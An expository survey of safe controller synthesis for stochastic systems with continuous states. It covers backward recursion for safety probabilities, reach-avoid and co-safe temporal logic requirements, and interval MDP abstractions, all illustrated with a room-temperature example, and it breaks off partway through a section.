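# Safe controller synthesis for stochastic systems with continuous states: probabilistic guarantees and imperfect models

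## Controlling a system under random disturbances

Safe controller synthesis means computing a rule for controlling a machine or process, together with a proof that under this rule the system stays out of danger with at least a stated probability. The system may be a drone, a chemical reactor, a car or a heated building. Its state, such as its position or temperature, varies continuously, and the system is subject to disturbances that nobody can predict exactly. Engineers traditionally deal with such disturbances through testing and generous design margins. In *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, a dissertation from Delft, Mathiesen (2026) argues that tests cover a limited number of scenarios, while a physical process has uncountably many. A proof can cover them all, but it requires a mathematical model of the system.

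The usual form is an equation that advances in steps:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the input (such as a force or heating power), w(k) is the random disturbance, and the function f, called the dynamics, maps these three to the next state. In their survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution. This assumption is convenient but doesn't fit weather well, since cold hours tend to follow cold hours. Mathiesen notes that one can relax it, for instance by letting the distribution vary over time or by assuming only that it belongs to a known set of distributions.

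The controller, which many papers call a policy or a strategy, is the rule that picks u(k). The simplest kind uses only the current state. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) defines controllers much more broadly, allowing them to use the whole history of states and even to choose inputs at random. The safe set is the collection of states that the designer accepts. A single visit outside it counts as a failure, even if the state returns immediately. Most discrete-time work checks this only at the time steps, so a room that overheats briefly between two readings still counts as safe.

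### A room that must stay near its setpoint

A very small example is enough to show most of the difficulties. Let x be the deviation of a room's temperature from its setpoint, in degrees, and let

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |u(k)| ≤ 0.5.

The disturbance w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. With a setpoint of 20 °C the room must therefore stay between 19 and 21 °C, which is also the comfort zone in one of the examples of Lavaei and colleagues. An input of zero means that the heater exactly replaces the heat that the room loses on average, and a negative input means that it supplies less. (Their own room is more realistic: at each step it loses 40% of its temperature difference to the outside air, and the heater has less effect the warmer the room already is.)

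An obvious controller cancels the deviation as far as the input limit allows. If the room is within half a degree of the setpoint, the controller sets u = −x and the next deviation is just the disturbance. The room then leaves the safe set only if |w| exceeds 1, which is five standard deviations and has a probability of about 5.7 in ten million. From the edge of the safe set, x = 1, the heater can reduce the expected deviation only to 0.5. A disturbance above 0.5 then takes the room out of the safe set, and the probability of this is 0.6%. The risk at the next step is therefore about ten thousand times higher at the edge of the safe set than in the middle, so much of safe control consists of staying away from the edge.

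### Why the requirement has to be a probability

Control theory often defines safety without probabilities. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) starts from such a definition, in which a system is safe if every trajectory that begins in the safe set stays there for all time. Worst-case methods establish this by assuming a limit on the size of the disturbance and checking that no sequence of disturbances within that limit can push the state out of the set.

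Gaussian noise is unbounded, so even the best controller, which aims the room's next state at the setpoint, leaves a risk of 5.7 in ten million at every step. Under any controller, the probability that the room stays safe for N steps is therefore at most (1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷)^N. This bound falls below one half after about 1.2 million steps, or a little over two years if each step lasts a minute. The probability of staying safe forever is zero. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) makes the same point with nearly the same system but harsher noise, whose standard deviation equals the half-width of the safe set, so the chance of failure is at least 30% at each step. The usual solution is to fix a number of steps, called a horizon, and require a high probability of staying safe for that long.

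The argument that a system under unbounded noise must eventually become unsafe needs a risk that never drops below some fixed level, and not every problem has one. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) therefore goes too far in stating that, under such noise, the probability of eventually entering any unsafe region is trivially 1. Suppose that only cold mattered in the room, so that the safe set were x ≥ −1 with no upper limit. A heater at full power would raise the temperature by 0.5 per step on average, and by a standard bound for random walks, the chance of ever falling below −1 from the setpoint would be under e⁻²⁵, or about one in seventy billion. When the room has both a lower and an upper limit, a finite horizon is unavoidable. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe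 Bounds* (2025) points out that safe sets without an outer limit have received rather little attention.

A 2021 paper by Clark on stochastic systems in continuous time claimed to prove that a suitable function of the state guarantees safety with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a toy counterexample and identifies the flaw in the proof. It also derives a modified condition under which safety with probability one does hold, and discusses the role of unbounded inputs in such results. A heater limited to 0.5 per step cannot supply unbounded inputs.

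Worst-case methods are the better choice when the disturbance is bounded and the inputs are strong enough to counteract it. If |w| never exceeds 0.5, the simple controller above is certain to keep the room safe forever. From x = 1, it brings the deviation down to 0.5, and the disturbance adds at most another 0.5. This argument does not depend on the distribution of the noise or on its independence from step to step, so it still holds during a week of cold wind, which would invalidate a probabilistic calculation that relies on those assumptions.

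But the verdict is sensitive to the limit. If the limit is 0.6, a worst-case analysis finds no safe controller, because an adversary who always pushes in the same direction gains 0.1 per step on the heater. To make the system unsafe from the setpoint, this adversary needs six disturbances in a row, all with the same sign and with magnitudes between 0.5 and 0.6. Under the example's Gaussian distribution, the chance of such a run is less than one in ten trillion. Cosner and colleagues call worst-case designs conservative because such designs protect against adversarial disturbances that are uncommon in practice. The opposite mistake is to assume a limit that does not exist. A designer who cuts the Gaussian off at 2.5 standard deviations gets |w| ≤ 0.5 and a proof that the system stays safe forever, but 1.2% of the actual disturbances exceed that limit.

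### Verification, synthesis and simulation

Verification checks whether a finished controller is safe. For a system without randomness, the answer is yes or no. For a stochastic system, verification means computing or tightly bounding the probability that the system meets its requirement (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*). Synthesis searches for a controller that makes this probability as large as possible. In the room example, verification takes the rule "cancel the deviation up to 0.5" and bounds the probability that the temperature stays within a degree for, say, 100 steps. Synthesis searches over all rules that respect the input limit and must also provide the bound for the rule it finds.

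One could also simulate the room many times and count the failures. If 1,000 independent runs of 100 steps produce no failure, then one may claim, with 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is below 0.3%. The 0.3% concerns the disturbances that the room will meet, and the 95% concerns the randomness of the simulated runs. Lavaei and colleagues describe this as a two-layer guarantee and contrast it with the single layer of a proof, in which the model alone implies the bound. Smaller risks also take more runs to bound. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the result applies only to the controller and starting temperature simulated.

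Simulation is still useful because it needs no special structure in f and works on systems far too large for any current proof technique. Lavaei and colleagues consider it suitable for verification but less efficient for synthesis. One reason is that a designer who simulates a thousand controllers and keeps the one with the fewest failures has partly selected for luck, so the confidence statement for a single controller no longer applies to the one selected.

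Both surveys claim that a controller with a formal proof needs no costly validation afterwards. That is true for the equation used to model the room, but doubtful for the room itself. Samari and colleagues themselves say that accurate models are often unavailable, and that existing ones tend to be either simplified or too complex to use.

### Too many states to list

Model checking has long been used to verify systems with finitely many states. It examines every state and, for probabilistic systems, computes how likely each one is to lead to a failure. This works for a lift with ten floors and a door, but not for a room, whose temperature can take uncountably many values between 19 and 21 °C. Mathiesen observes that computing the safety probability exactly is intractable even for one-dimensional linear systems with Gaussian noise, the simplest case of practical interest, which includes the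 room. The safety probability therefore has to be bounded, and the bounds must be sound, meaning that they never make the system look safer than it is.

Calculating the risk on a fine grid of temperatures does not yet give a sound bound, since the room will almost always be somewhere between two grid points. To fill the gaps one needs to know how fast the risk can change. A Lipschitz constant supplies this. It is a number L such that

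|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all x and y,

in other words an upper limit on how much the output of g can change per unit change of its input. Take g(x) to be the chance that the room leaves the safe set at the next step under the simple controller. Its steepest slope lies at the edge of the safe set and is about 0.088 per degree. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01 every temperature lies within 0.005 of a grid point, so the risk there differs from the risk at the grid point by at most 0.00044.

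This correction is tolerable at the edge of the safe set, where the true risk is 0.0062, but in the middle it is more than 700 times the true risk. The bound is valid everywhere but very loose where the room spends most of its time, because a single constant has to cover the steepest place. Finer grids and separate constants for separate regions both help, but they require more computation. Lavaei and colleagues apply the same idea to the probability density of the next state. Their constant grows without limit as the noise shrinks, because a narrower bell curve is steeper.

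### Randomness and ignorance

So far, the only uncertainty has been the disturbance, whose distribution was given. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) uses a drone to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The drone flies in wind, and the designer knows from weather records how often gusts of each strength occur. This randomness in the system itself is called aleatoric uncertainty. The designer also knows that the drone's mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, but not its exact value. The mass is fixed and could be found by weighing the drone, so this uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance that more knowledge could reduce.

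The mass matters because it decides what the input does. In their model the velocity v changes according to

v(k+1) = (1 − 0.1τ/m) · v(k) + (τ/m) · u(k) + noise,

where m is the mass and τ the length of a step. The same push therefore changes the velocity of the lightest possible drone by 1.67 times as much as that of the heaviest.

Badings and colleagues look for one controller, with one lower bound on the probability of success that holds for every mass in the interval. They put a probability distribution on the wind but not on the mass, because the designer has no information about which masses are likely. The bound therefore averages over the wind and takes the worst case over the mass.

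The room example shows what goes wrong if one treats ignorance as noise. Suppose the room also loses an unknown 0 to 0.6 degrees per step, perhaps through a window that may be open. If the loss were drawn uniformly from that range at each step, it would average 0.3, which the heater can make up. But if the window stays open and the loss is always 0.6, the heater at full power falls short by 0.1 per step, and the room cools until it leaves the safe set. The shortfall accumulates because the loss is fixed, whereas fresh draws would tend to cancel out over time. However, a controller designed for the worst case must work for every possible mass or window position, so it may do worse than one designed for the true value, and the wider the interval, the lower the probability it can guarantee.

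### Where the field comes from

Research on controlling systems under random disturbances combines three fields. Stochastic control contributed dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the horizon. The study of hybrid systems contributed models that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, as in a thermostat, and probabilistic model checking contributed precise languages for requirements and algorithms for finite models. Lavaei and colleagues trace the continuous-time foundations to work by Davis in 1993 on processes that move deterministically between random jumps, which Hu and colleagues extended in 2000 to processes with continuous noise. Two books published in 2006, one by Blom and colleagues and one by Cassandras and Lygeros, gave the first comprehensive account of stochastic hybrid systems. In the same year, Amin and colleagues introduced the discrete-time version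 and showed how to compute safety probabilities for it, and Abate and colleagues generalized this work in 2008. In 2007, Prajna and colleagues bounded the risk in continuous time with a single function of the state. Mathiesen dates the theory underlying this approach to the 1960s. In 2010, Ramponi and colleagues connected a standard logic of probabilistic model checking to dynamic programming.

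## The probability of staying safe

The safety probability of a controller is the probability that the state lies in the safe set at every step of the horizon. For a safe set A, a horizon of N steps and a starting state x(0), it is

P(x(0) ∈ A, x(1) ∈ A, …, x(N) ∈ A).

Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2008), rewrite the safety probability as the average of a product. They assign each step the value 1 if the state is in A and 0 otherwise, then multiply the values. The product is 1 for a run that stays in A and 0 for a run that leaves even once, so its average over all runs is the safety probability. This form makes it possible to compute the probability one step at a time.

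### Working backwards from the last step

Let V(k)(x) be the highest probability, over all controllers, of staying safe from step k to the end of the horizon when the state at step k is x. At the last step nothing more can go wrong, so V(N)(x) is 1 inside A and 0 outside. At any earlier step, a state outside A has already failed. From a state inside A the controller picks an input u, the disturbance then decides the next state x', and the best possible chance from there on is V(k+1)(x'). Averaging over the disturbance and taking the best input gives

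V(k)(x) = max over u of E[V(k+1)(x')] for x in A, and V(k)(x) = 0 for x outside A.

Applying this rule N times, starting from V(N), gives V(0). Its value at the starting state is the highest safety probability that any controller can achieve, and the maximizing inputs form a controller that achieves it. To verify a finished controller, one uses that controller's input at each step instead of maximizing over inputs. The rule requires disturbances to be independent across time steps. Otherwise, the probability of staying safe would depend on recent disturbances as well as on x, and the state would have to include them.

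Abate and colleagues point out that a best controller may not exist. Suppose the heater could approach its limit of 0.5 but never reach it. Then, from x = 1, there would be a slightly better input for every permitted input. They prove that a best controller exists under a mild condition on the inputs, which always holds when the number of inputs is finite.

In the room example, the earlier rule, which cancels the deviation up to 0.5, is the best controller at every step and for every horizon. V(N) is symmetric about the setpoint and never increases with distance from it. The average of such a function over symmetric, single-peaked noise is highest when the expected next state is as close to the setpoint as possible. The averaged function has the same shape, so the same argument applies at every step.

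The one-step exit risks of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ from x = 0 and 0.0062 from x = 1 grow with the horizon. With two steps to go, the risk from x = 0 is 1.24 × 10⁻⁶. This is slightly more than double the one-step risk because the first disturbance has a 1.2% chance of moving the temperature more than half a degree from the setpoint, and from there the heater cannot bring the expected deviation back to zero in one step. Over 100 steps, numerical integration gives a risk of about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ from x = 0 and 0.0064 from x = 1, so nearly all the risk of starting at the edge comes from the first step.

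A designer may also ask which starting states meet a required safety probability. For the room, a controller can achieve 0.999 over 100 steps from any temperature within about 0.87 degrees of the setpoint. Abate and colleagues call the set of all such states a maximal probabilistic safe set, and they compute several for a harder heating problem. Two adjacent rooms must stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for 60 steps of ten minutes, with 6 °C outside. Only one room's heater can run at a time, and a command to switch works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1 and leads to the wrong setting with probability 0.1. The sets shrink as the required probability rises, and they are lopsided because both rooms tend to cool. The best controller hardly changes over time except in the last few steps, so its first rule could be used throughout with little loss.

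### Why there is no formula

With one step to go, the room's safety probability is the difference between two values of the normal distribution function. With two steps to go, it is the integral over the safe set of that difference, weighted by a bell curve. This integral has no standard formula. Each further step adds another integral, so a horizon of 100 steps gives a 100-dimensional integral.

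The safety probability is hard to compute even for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Their future states are Gaussian and so usually easy to predict, but the safety probability concerns only the runs that have not yet left the safe set. Removing the other runs at every step truncates the distribution, so it is no longer Gaussian. *Approximate Stochastic Reachability for High Dimensional Systems* (2019) likewise attributes the difficulty to the expectation in the recursion. For most systems, one must also find the best input at every state.

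V(k) also jumps at the edge of the safe set. For the room over 100 steps, it falls from 0.9936 at x = 1 to zero just beyond it. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) state in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that such jumps make it harder to prove that approximations converge to the true probability as they become finer. In practice, one solves the recursion approximately on a grid. With 100 points per room, the grid has 10,000 points for two rooms and 10²⁰ for ten.

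### Reaching a goal on the way

Many tasks end when the system arrives somewhere. A drone should reach its landing pad without first hitting a building, and what would have happened afterwards does not matter. This is a reach-avoid requirement. Its recursion differs from the one for safety only in the goal set, where V(k) is 1:

V(k)(x) = 1 in the goal set, max over u of E[V(k+1)(x')] elsewhere in the safe set, and 0 outside the safe set.

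At the last step, V(N) is 1 in the goal set and 0 everywhere else, because a run that has not reached it by then has failed.

Summers and Lygeros, in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010), distinguish between reaching the goal at some time within the horizon and being in it at the final step. Suppose the room starts at x = 1 and the goal is to come within a quarter of a degree of the setpoint. The best controller achieves this at some point in the next ten steps with probability 0.99, but the probability of being that close at the tenth step is about 0.78, because a single disturbance exceeds a quarter of a degree in about one case out of five. The first kind of probability is relevant for a drone that has to land, and the second for a satellite that must be in position at the moment of docking.

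Changing the system can also reduce the first kind of reach-avoid problem to a simpler one. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) freezes the state as soon as it enters the goal or leaves the safe set. A run of the original system then succeeds exactly when the modified system's state is in the goal at the end of the horizon, so a method that bounds the probability of being in a set at a given time can also bound the probability of success.

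### Safety without a time limit

Under Gaussian noise, no controller can keep the room safe forever, and even the best one has a 50% chance of failing within about a million steps. Its average risk per step is about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, above the minimum of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, because the room's temperature is sometimes more than half a degree off. If the risk were always at the minimum, the chance of failure would reach 50% after about 1.2 million steps.

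*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that, under a fixed controller, a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some state exactly when the safe set contains a nonempty subset that the system never leaves once inside. If such a subset exists, the system stays safe forever from any state in it. For the converse, let M > 0 be the highest probability of staying safe forever from any state, and let x be a state where the probability equals M. This probability is the average of the corresponding probabilities at the next state, none of which can exceed M, so it can equal M only if the next state almost surely has probability M too. The same holds at every later step, so the states with probability M form a set that the system never leaves.

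The argument needs a state where the maximum is attained, so the proof assumes that the safe set is closed and bounded and that the probability is sufficiently continuous. The conclusion can fail when the safe set is unbounded, as in the room where only cold matters. At full power the room almost certainly never becomes too cold, but a large enough disturbance could take it out of the safe set from any temperature, so it is not certain to stay in any subset of the safe set. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) states the general idea as a requirement that the safe set contain an "attractor". This is good intuition for bounded safe sets but too strong for unbounded ones.

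Such a subset can exist when the noise is bounded. With disturbances of at most 0.5, the room's whole safe set is such a subset, and the probability of staying safe forever is 1. With random disturbances of up to 0.6, that probability is 0, although the run of large disturbances needed to push the room out of the safe set is too rare to matter in a real building. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore a poor measure of danger, since it can drop from 1 to 0 while the risk over any realistic period barely changes.

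The probability of staying safe forever is also very sensitive to errors in the model. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) observes that a bound on the one-step error does not in general extend to an infinite horizon. Suppose the room's disturbances stay within 0.5, except that once in a billion steps on average somebody leaves the front door open and the temperature falls by three degrees. A model that leaves out the door has an error of one in a billion in its probabilities at each step. Under this model, the room stays safe forever with probability 1, but the true probability is 0. Over 100 steps, the same omission changes the safety probability by at most one in ten million.

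### The risk of a step and the risk of a run

Even a strict limit on the risk per step can allow a high risk over a long run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps stays safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, and a run of 1,000 steps with probability of about 0.37.

The steps of a control system are rarely independent, since a room near the edge of the safe set now will probably be in more danger at the next step too. The figure of 0.905 still holds as a lower bound if, from every safe state, the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is at most 0.001. The probability of staying safe for the whole run is the product of the probabilities of staying safe at each step, given that the room has stayed safe until then, and each of these 100 factors is at least 0.999.

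Often the limit is weaker and concerns only the forecast made at the start, as in many predictive controllers, which plan several steps ahead and limit the risk at each planned step. It then guarantees that at any one future step the room is outside the safe set with probability at most 0.001. For the whole run one can use the union bound, which holds for any events, however they depend on one another:

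P(unsafe at some step) ≤ P(unsafe at step 1) + … + P(unsafe at step N).

If each step has a 0.001 probability of being unsafe, the union bound gives a risk of at most 0.1 over 100 steps, close to the 0.095 for independent steps. The bound is nearly exact when failures are rare and seldom occur together. If a single cause makes all 100 steps unsafe, such as a boiler that is broken on one day in a thousand, the true risk of the run is 0.001 and the bound overstates it a hundredfold.

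The bound overstates the risk because its right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps, which counts a failed run once for every step it spends outside the safe set. If failed runs spend 20 steps outside on average, the sum is 20 times the probability of ever leaving. A designer who assigns a penalty of 1 to every unsafe step and minimizes the expected total is therefore minimizing the union bound. The resulting controller may differ from the one that maximizes the safety probability, because this objective favours brief failures over rare ones. Over long horizons the bound can also exceed 1, which makes it uninformative. With a risk of 0.001 per step, this happens beyond 1,000 steps.

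Dividing an allowed risk evenly among the steps is also conservative. If the room may leave the safe set with probability at most 1% over 100 steps, an even split allows 0.01% per step. No controller can satisfy this starting from x = 1, because the first step alone carries a risk of 0.62%. Yet the risk over the entire run is 0.64%, well within the original limit. The backward recursion avoids both problems because it counts each failed run once and lets the controller accept more risk at one step in exchange for less at another.

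### Requirements that need a memory

Some requirements concern the order of events. For example, a cleaning robot must reach its charging station without hitting anything, and if it has driven over a wet floor, it must first cross a carpet to dry its wheels. The robot's position alone doesn't determine whether it can take the direct route to the station, because that also depends on whether its wheels are wet.

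Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements of this kind. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, a paper on a software tool for controller synthesis, use a fragment known as syntactically co-safe linear temporal logic. Its formulas start from labels attached to regions of the state space, such as "wet" or "goal". One can negate a label and combine formulas with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "next" and "until" (U). The formula "a U b" means that b holds at some step and a holds at every step before it. The robot's requirement becomes

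(¬unsafe ∧ (¬wet ∨ (¬goal U carpet))) U goal.

The formula requires the robot to reach the goal. At every step before that, the robot must be outside the unsafe regions, and if it is on the wet floor, it must reach the carpet before the goal. The formula expresses "if wet, then carpet first" as "not wet, or carpet first" because the fragment allows negation only in front of labels.

A requirement is "co-safe" if every run that meets it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can change this. Reach-avoid requirements are co-safe, because a robot that has reached the goal safely has succeeded whatever happens next. Staying safe for 100 steps is also co-safe, and can be written as "safe now, and safe at the next step, and so on". Staying safe forever is not, because it can't be confirmed after finitely many steps. Gracia and Lahijanian use a related logic for finite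 runs, which also has an "always" operator, and seek the highest probability of meeting the requirement within T steps.

An algorithm can translate a co-safe formula into a finite automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads the labels one step at a time. The robot's automaton needs four states: "dry", "wet", "done" and "failed". Once it reaches "done" or "failed", it stays there. From "dry" and "wet", it keeps its current state when the robot is in a region without a label, and otherwise changes as follows.

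| Current state | On wet floor | On carpet | At goal | In unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Wet | Dry | Done | Failed |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Failed | Failed |

One then combines the automaton with the robot. A state of this combined system, called the product, is a pair (x, q), where x is the robot's physical state and q is the state of the automaton. When the robot moves to x', the automaton reads the labels of x' and moves to q'. The requirement has thereby turned into plain reachability of "done", and the recursion is almost unchanged:

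V(k)(x, q) = max over u of E[V(k+1)(x', q')], with V(k) = 1 if q is "done" and 0 if q is "failed".

At the end of the horizon, V(N) is 1 for "done" and 0 for all other states. The resulting controller chooses its input based on x and q. Badings, Gracia and colleagues note that this finite memory is enough, so a controller that uses the complete history could not achieve a higher probability.

Suppose the robot stands in a doorway and can take either a direct route or a detour over the carpet. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.98 if the robot's wheels are dry, and the detour succeeds with probability 0.95 whether they are wet or dry. If the wheels are wet in 30% of runs, the best choice for a controller that uses only the position is always to take the detour, which gives a success probability of 0.95. A controller that also uses the automaton's state as memory can take the direct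 route only when the wheels are dry, which raises the probability to 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.971.

The memory makes the computation larger. The robot's automaton has two undecided states, so one has to solve the recursion twice for each position, once for dry wheels and once for wet ones. In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

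## Finite abstractions of a continuous state space

For a system with finitely many states, the average in the backward recursion is a finite sum, which a computer can evaluate directly. A finite abstraction brings a continuous system into this form by dividing the state space into cells, treating each cell as a single state of a new model, and bounding the probability of moving from one cell to another. If the bounds hold for every point in each cell, any safety probability guaranteed for the finite model also holds for the original system. The designer must either know the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbance or estimate the transition probabilities from samples.

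### From cells to intervals

For the room, we can divide the range of deviations from −1 to 1 into four cells, each half a degree wide, and add a fifth state for everything outside. The heater uses the same input throughout a cell, chosen to move the middle of the cell as close to the setpoint as the input limit allows. For the cell from 0 to 0.5, this input is −0.25, so the expected next deviation lies between −0.25 and 0.25, depending on where in the cell the room starts. The probability of each next state therefore also depends on the starting point.

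| Next state | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.00009 | 0.106 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.106 | 0.789 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.789 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.00009 | 0.106 |
| Outside | 0.0000006 | 0.00009 |

A finite model with such intervals in place of exact transition probabilities is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). Each cell and input has an ambiguity set, which consists of all distributions over the next state whose probabilities lie within the intervals. This set contains the true distribution for every starting temperature in the cell, but also distributions that cannot occur. For example, some of them give both outer cells a probability of 0.106, although the colder cell is that likely only if the room starts at 0 and the warmer one only if it starts at 0.5. These spurious distributions make the final bound more pessimistic than necessary.

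Mathiesen describes how to calculate the intervals for any system with additive Gaussian noise. One first computes the set Y of all next states that the system could reach from the cell without noise, then finds the points of Y from which the noise is most and least likely to carry the system into the target cell. If Y is a box and the noise on different axes is independent, the highest probability is the product of the highest probabilities along each axis, and likewise for the lowest. For nonlinear dynamics, Y can have a complicated shape, but one can replace it with a box that contains it, since a larger Y can only widen the intervals.

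### Planning against the worst case

Let V(k)(s) now be a lower bound on the probability of staying safe from step k onwards, valid for every point of cell s. At the last step it is 1 for the safe cells, and for the outside state it is always 0. For the safe cells at earlier steps,

V(k)(s) = max over u of min over γ in Γ(s,u) of Σ γ(s') · V(k+1)(s'),

where Γ(s,u) is the ambiguity set and the sum runs over all next states s'. One can think of the minimum as the move of an adversary, who picks the least favourable distribution after the controller has picked the input. This max-min recursion goes by the name of robust dynamic programming.

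The soundness proof also works backwards. Suppose V(k+1) is a valid lower bound for every cell. From a point x in cell s, the system moves to each cell s' with some true probability γ(s'), so its chance of staying safe is at least Σ γ(s') · V(k+1)(s'). Since γ is in Γ(s,u), this sum is at least the minimum over Γ(s,u), and the bound is therefore also valid at step k. On the real system, the controller finds the cell containing the current state and applies the input that gave the maximum there.

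Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an upper bound. Gracia and Lahijanian show that the interval between the two bounds contains both the probability that this controller achieves and the highest probability that any controller with the same inputs could achieve. If the interval is narrow, both bounds are tight and a better controller could raise the probability only slightly.

The inner minimum is a linear program, but for intervals a greedy method solves it much faster. Suppose there are three possible next cells with safety probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the intervals for moving to them are [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.05, 0.2]. Each cell first gets its lower bound, which leaves 0.35 to distribute. The adversary gives as much as possible to the worst cell, which can take another 0.15, and gives the remaining 0.2 to the second-worst. The transition probabilities are then 0.5,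 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst case is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. For the best case, the order is reversed. The first cell takes another 0.3 and the second takes the remaining 0.05, which gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.875. The greedy order is optimal because shifting probability from a better cell to a worse one always lowers the sum.

With the room divided into four cells, this procedure guarantees a safety probability of about 0.83 over 100 steps from anywhere within half a degree of the setpoint. The true probability under the same coarse controller is above 0.98, so the guarantee is low mainly because the analysis is conservative. With eight cells, each a quarter of a degree wide, the guarantee rises to about 0.9975. The best controller achieves 0.99993 from the setpoint.

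### One point per cell and an error term

An older approach represents each cell by a single point, usually its center, and uses the exact transition probabilities from that point. This gives an ordinary Markov decision process, with one probability for each transition. One solves it without an adversary and then subtracts an error term to account for the other points in the cell.

Suppose the room's temperature range is divided into 200 cells, each 0.01 degrees wide. Moving the starting temperature from the middle of a cell to its edge changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most about 0.01. In the simplest version of the argument, these errors add up over the horizon, so after 100 steps the error term is about 1 and the guarantee is worthless. This calculation would need about 80,000 cells to match the 0.9975 that the IMDP gives with eight.

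The difference is so large because the error term is computed as if every bit of misplaced probability moved the room from certain safety to certain failure. An IMDP limits where the adversary can move that probability. From a cell near the setpoint, the adversary can shift a fair amount to the neighbouring cells but hardly any to the outside.

Gracia and Lahijanian trace the older approach to a 2010 paper by Abate, Katoen and colleagues, whose error bound shrinks to zero as the cells become finer but is loose in practice. They credit a 2015 paper by Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta with moving the error into the intervals. The older approach still has users, and more careful versions keep the error from growing linearly with the horizon. One is SySCoRe, a toolbox that Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) describe alongside its competitors in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The way it couples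 the system to its finite model prevents this growth, so it can give useful bounds even for requirements without a time limit.

### Whether finer cells always help

For the room, the bounds approach the true probability as the cells shrink, provided the intervals are as tight as possible. Once the cells are small, halving their width halves each transition probability but cuts the width of its interval to about a quarter. The number of intervals doubles, so the adversary's total freedom falls by about half.

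For general nonlinear systems, however, Gracia and Lahijanian warn that a finer partition can leave the bounds unchanged or even make them worse. In their 2026 paper, they identify a condition that rules this out, called vanishing ambiguity. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. The ambiguity diameter of an abstraction is the largest such distance between any two distributions in the same ambiguity set. If it goes to zero with the cell size, both bounds and the probability the controller achieves converge to the optimal probability. An algorithm that keeps refining the cells will therefore reach any desired accuracy in finite time. This holds for every requirement in their temporal logic and every finite horizon. It is not known whether the condition is also necessary.

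Many IMDPs fail this test because of how their designers compute the intervals. When the noise is not Gaussian or enters the dynamics nonlinearly, there is often no formula for the highest and lowest transition probabilities. A common alternative is to divide the possible disturbances into slices, each with a known probability, and compute the reachable set for each slice, which is the set of states the system could reach from the given cell with a disturbance from that slice. The lower bound for a target cell is the total probability of the slices whose reachable sets lie entirely inside it. The upper bound is the total probability of the slices whose reachable sets touch it.

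For the room, with cells and slices both 0.01 degrees wide, this makes every reachable set 0.02 degrees wide. No reachable set fits into a single cell, so all the lower bounds for moving to a safe cell are zero. Each set also touches at least two cells, so each slice counts at least twice among the upper bounds. The adversary may therefore at least double the probability of the cells far from the setpoint and assign zero probability to those near it. Smaller cells do not help, because the reachable sets and the cells shrink together.

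Gracia and Lahijanian's proof uses a more extreme counterexample, in which the dynamics stretch some region of the state space and the system reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.5. Every slice that leads to the goal reaches at least two of the goal's cells, so the upper bounds for these cells add up to at least 1, while their lower bounds are all zero. The IMDP therefore bounds the success probability only between 0 and 1, however fine the partition. This result applies to intervals built from reachable sets. IMDPs with tighter intervals can converge, as in the room example.

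Lower bounds of zero also complicate requirements without a time limit, such as returning to a charging station again and again. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an IMDP stable if every possible transition has a lower bound above zero. The adversary can then make a transition less likely but can't remove it, so the automata used for ordinary Markov decision processes still work. If the lower bound is zero, the adversary can permanently block the way to the charging station. Verification then resembles a two-player game and needs a more restrictive automaton.

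### Fixed probabilities for groups of cells

A reachable set contains information that the intervals lose. If a set of disturbances has probability 0.2 and always takes the system into one of two neighbouring cells, the probabilities of those two cells must sum to at least 0.2. Separate intervals for the two cells don't include this constraint, so the adversary can assign both cells zero probability.

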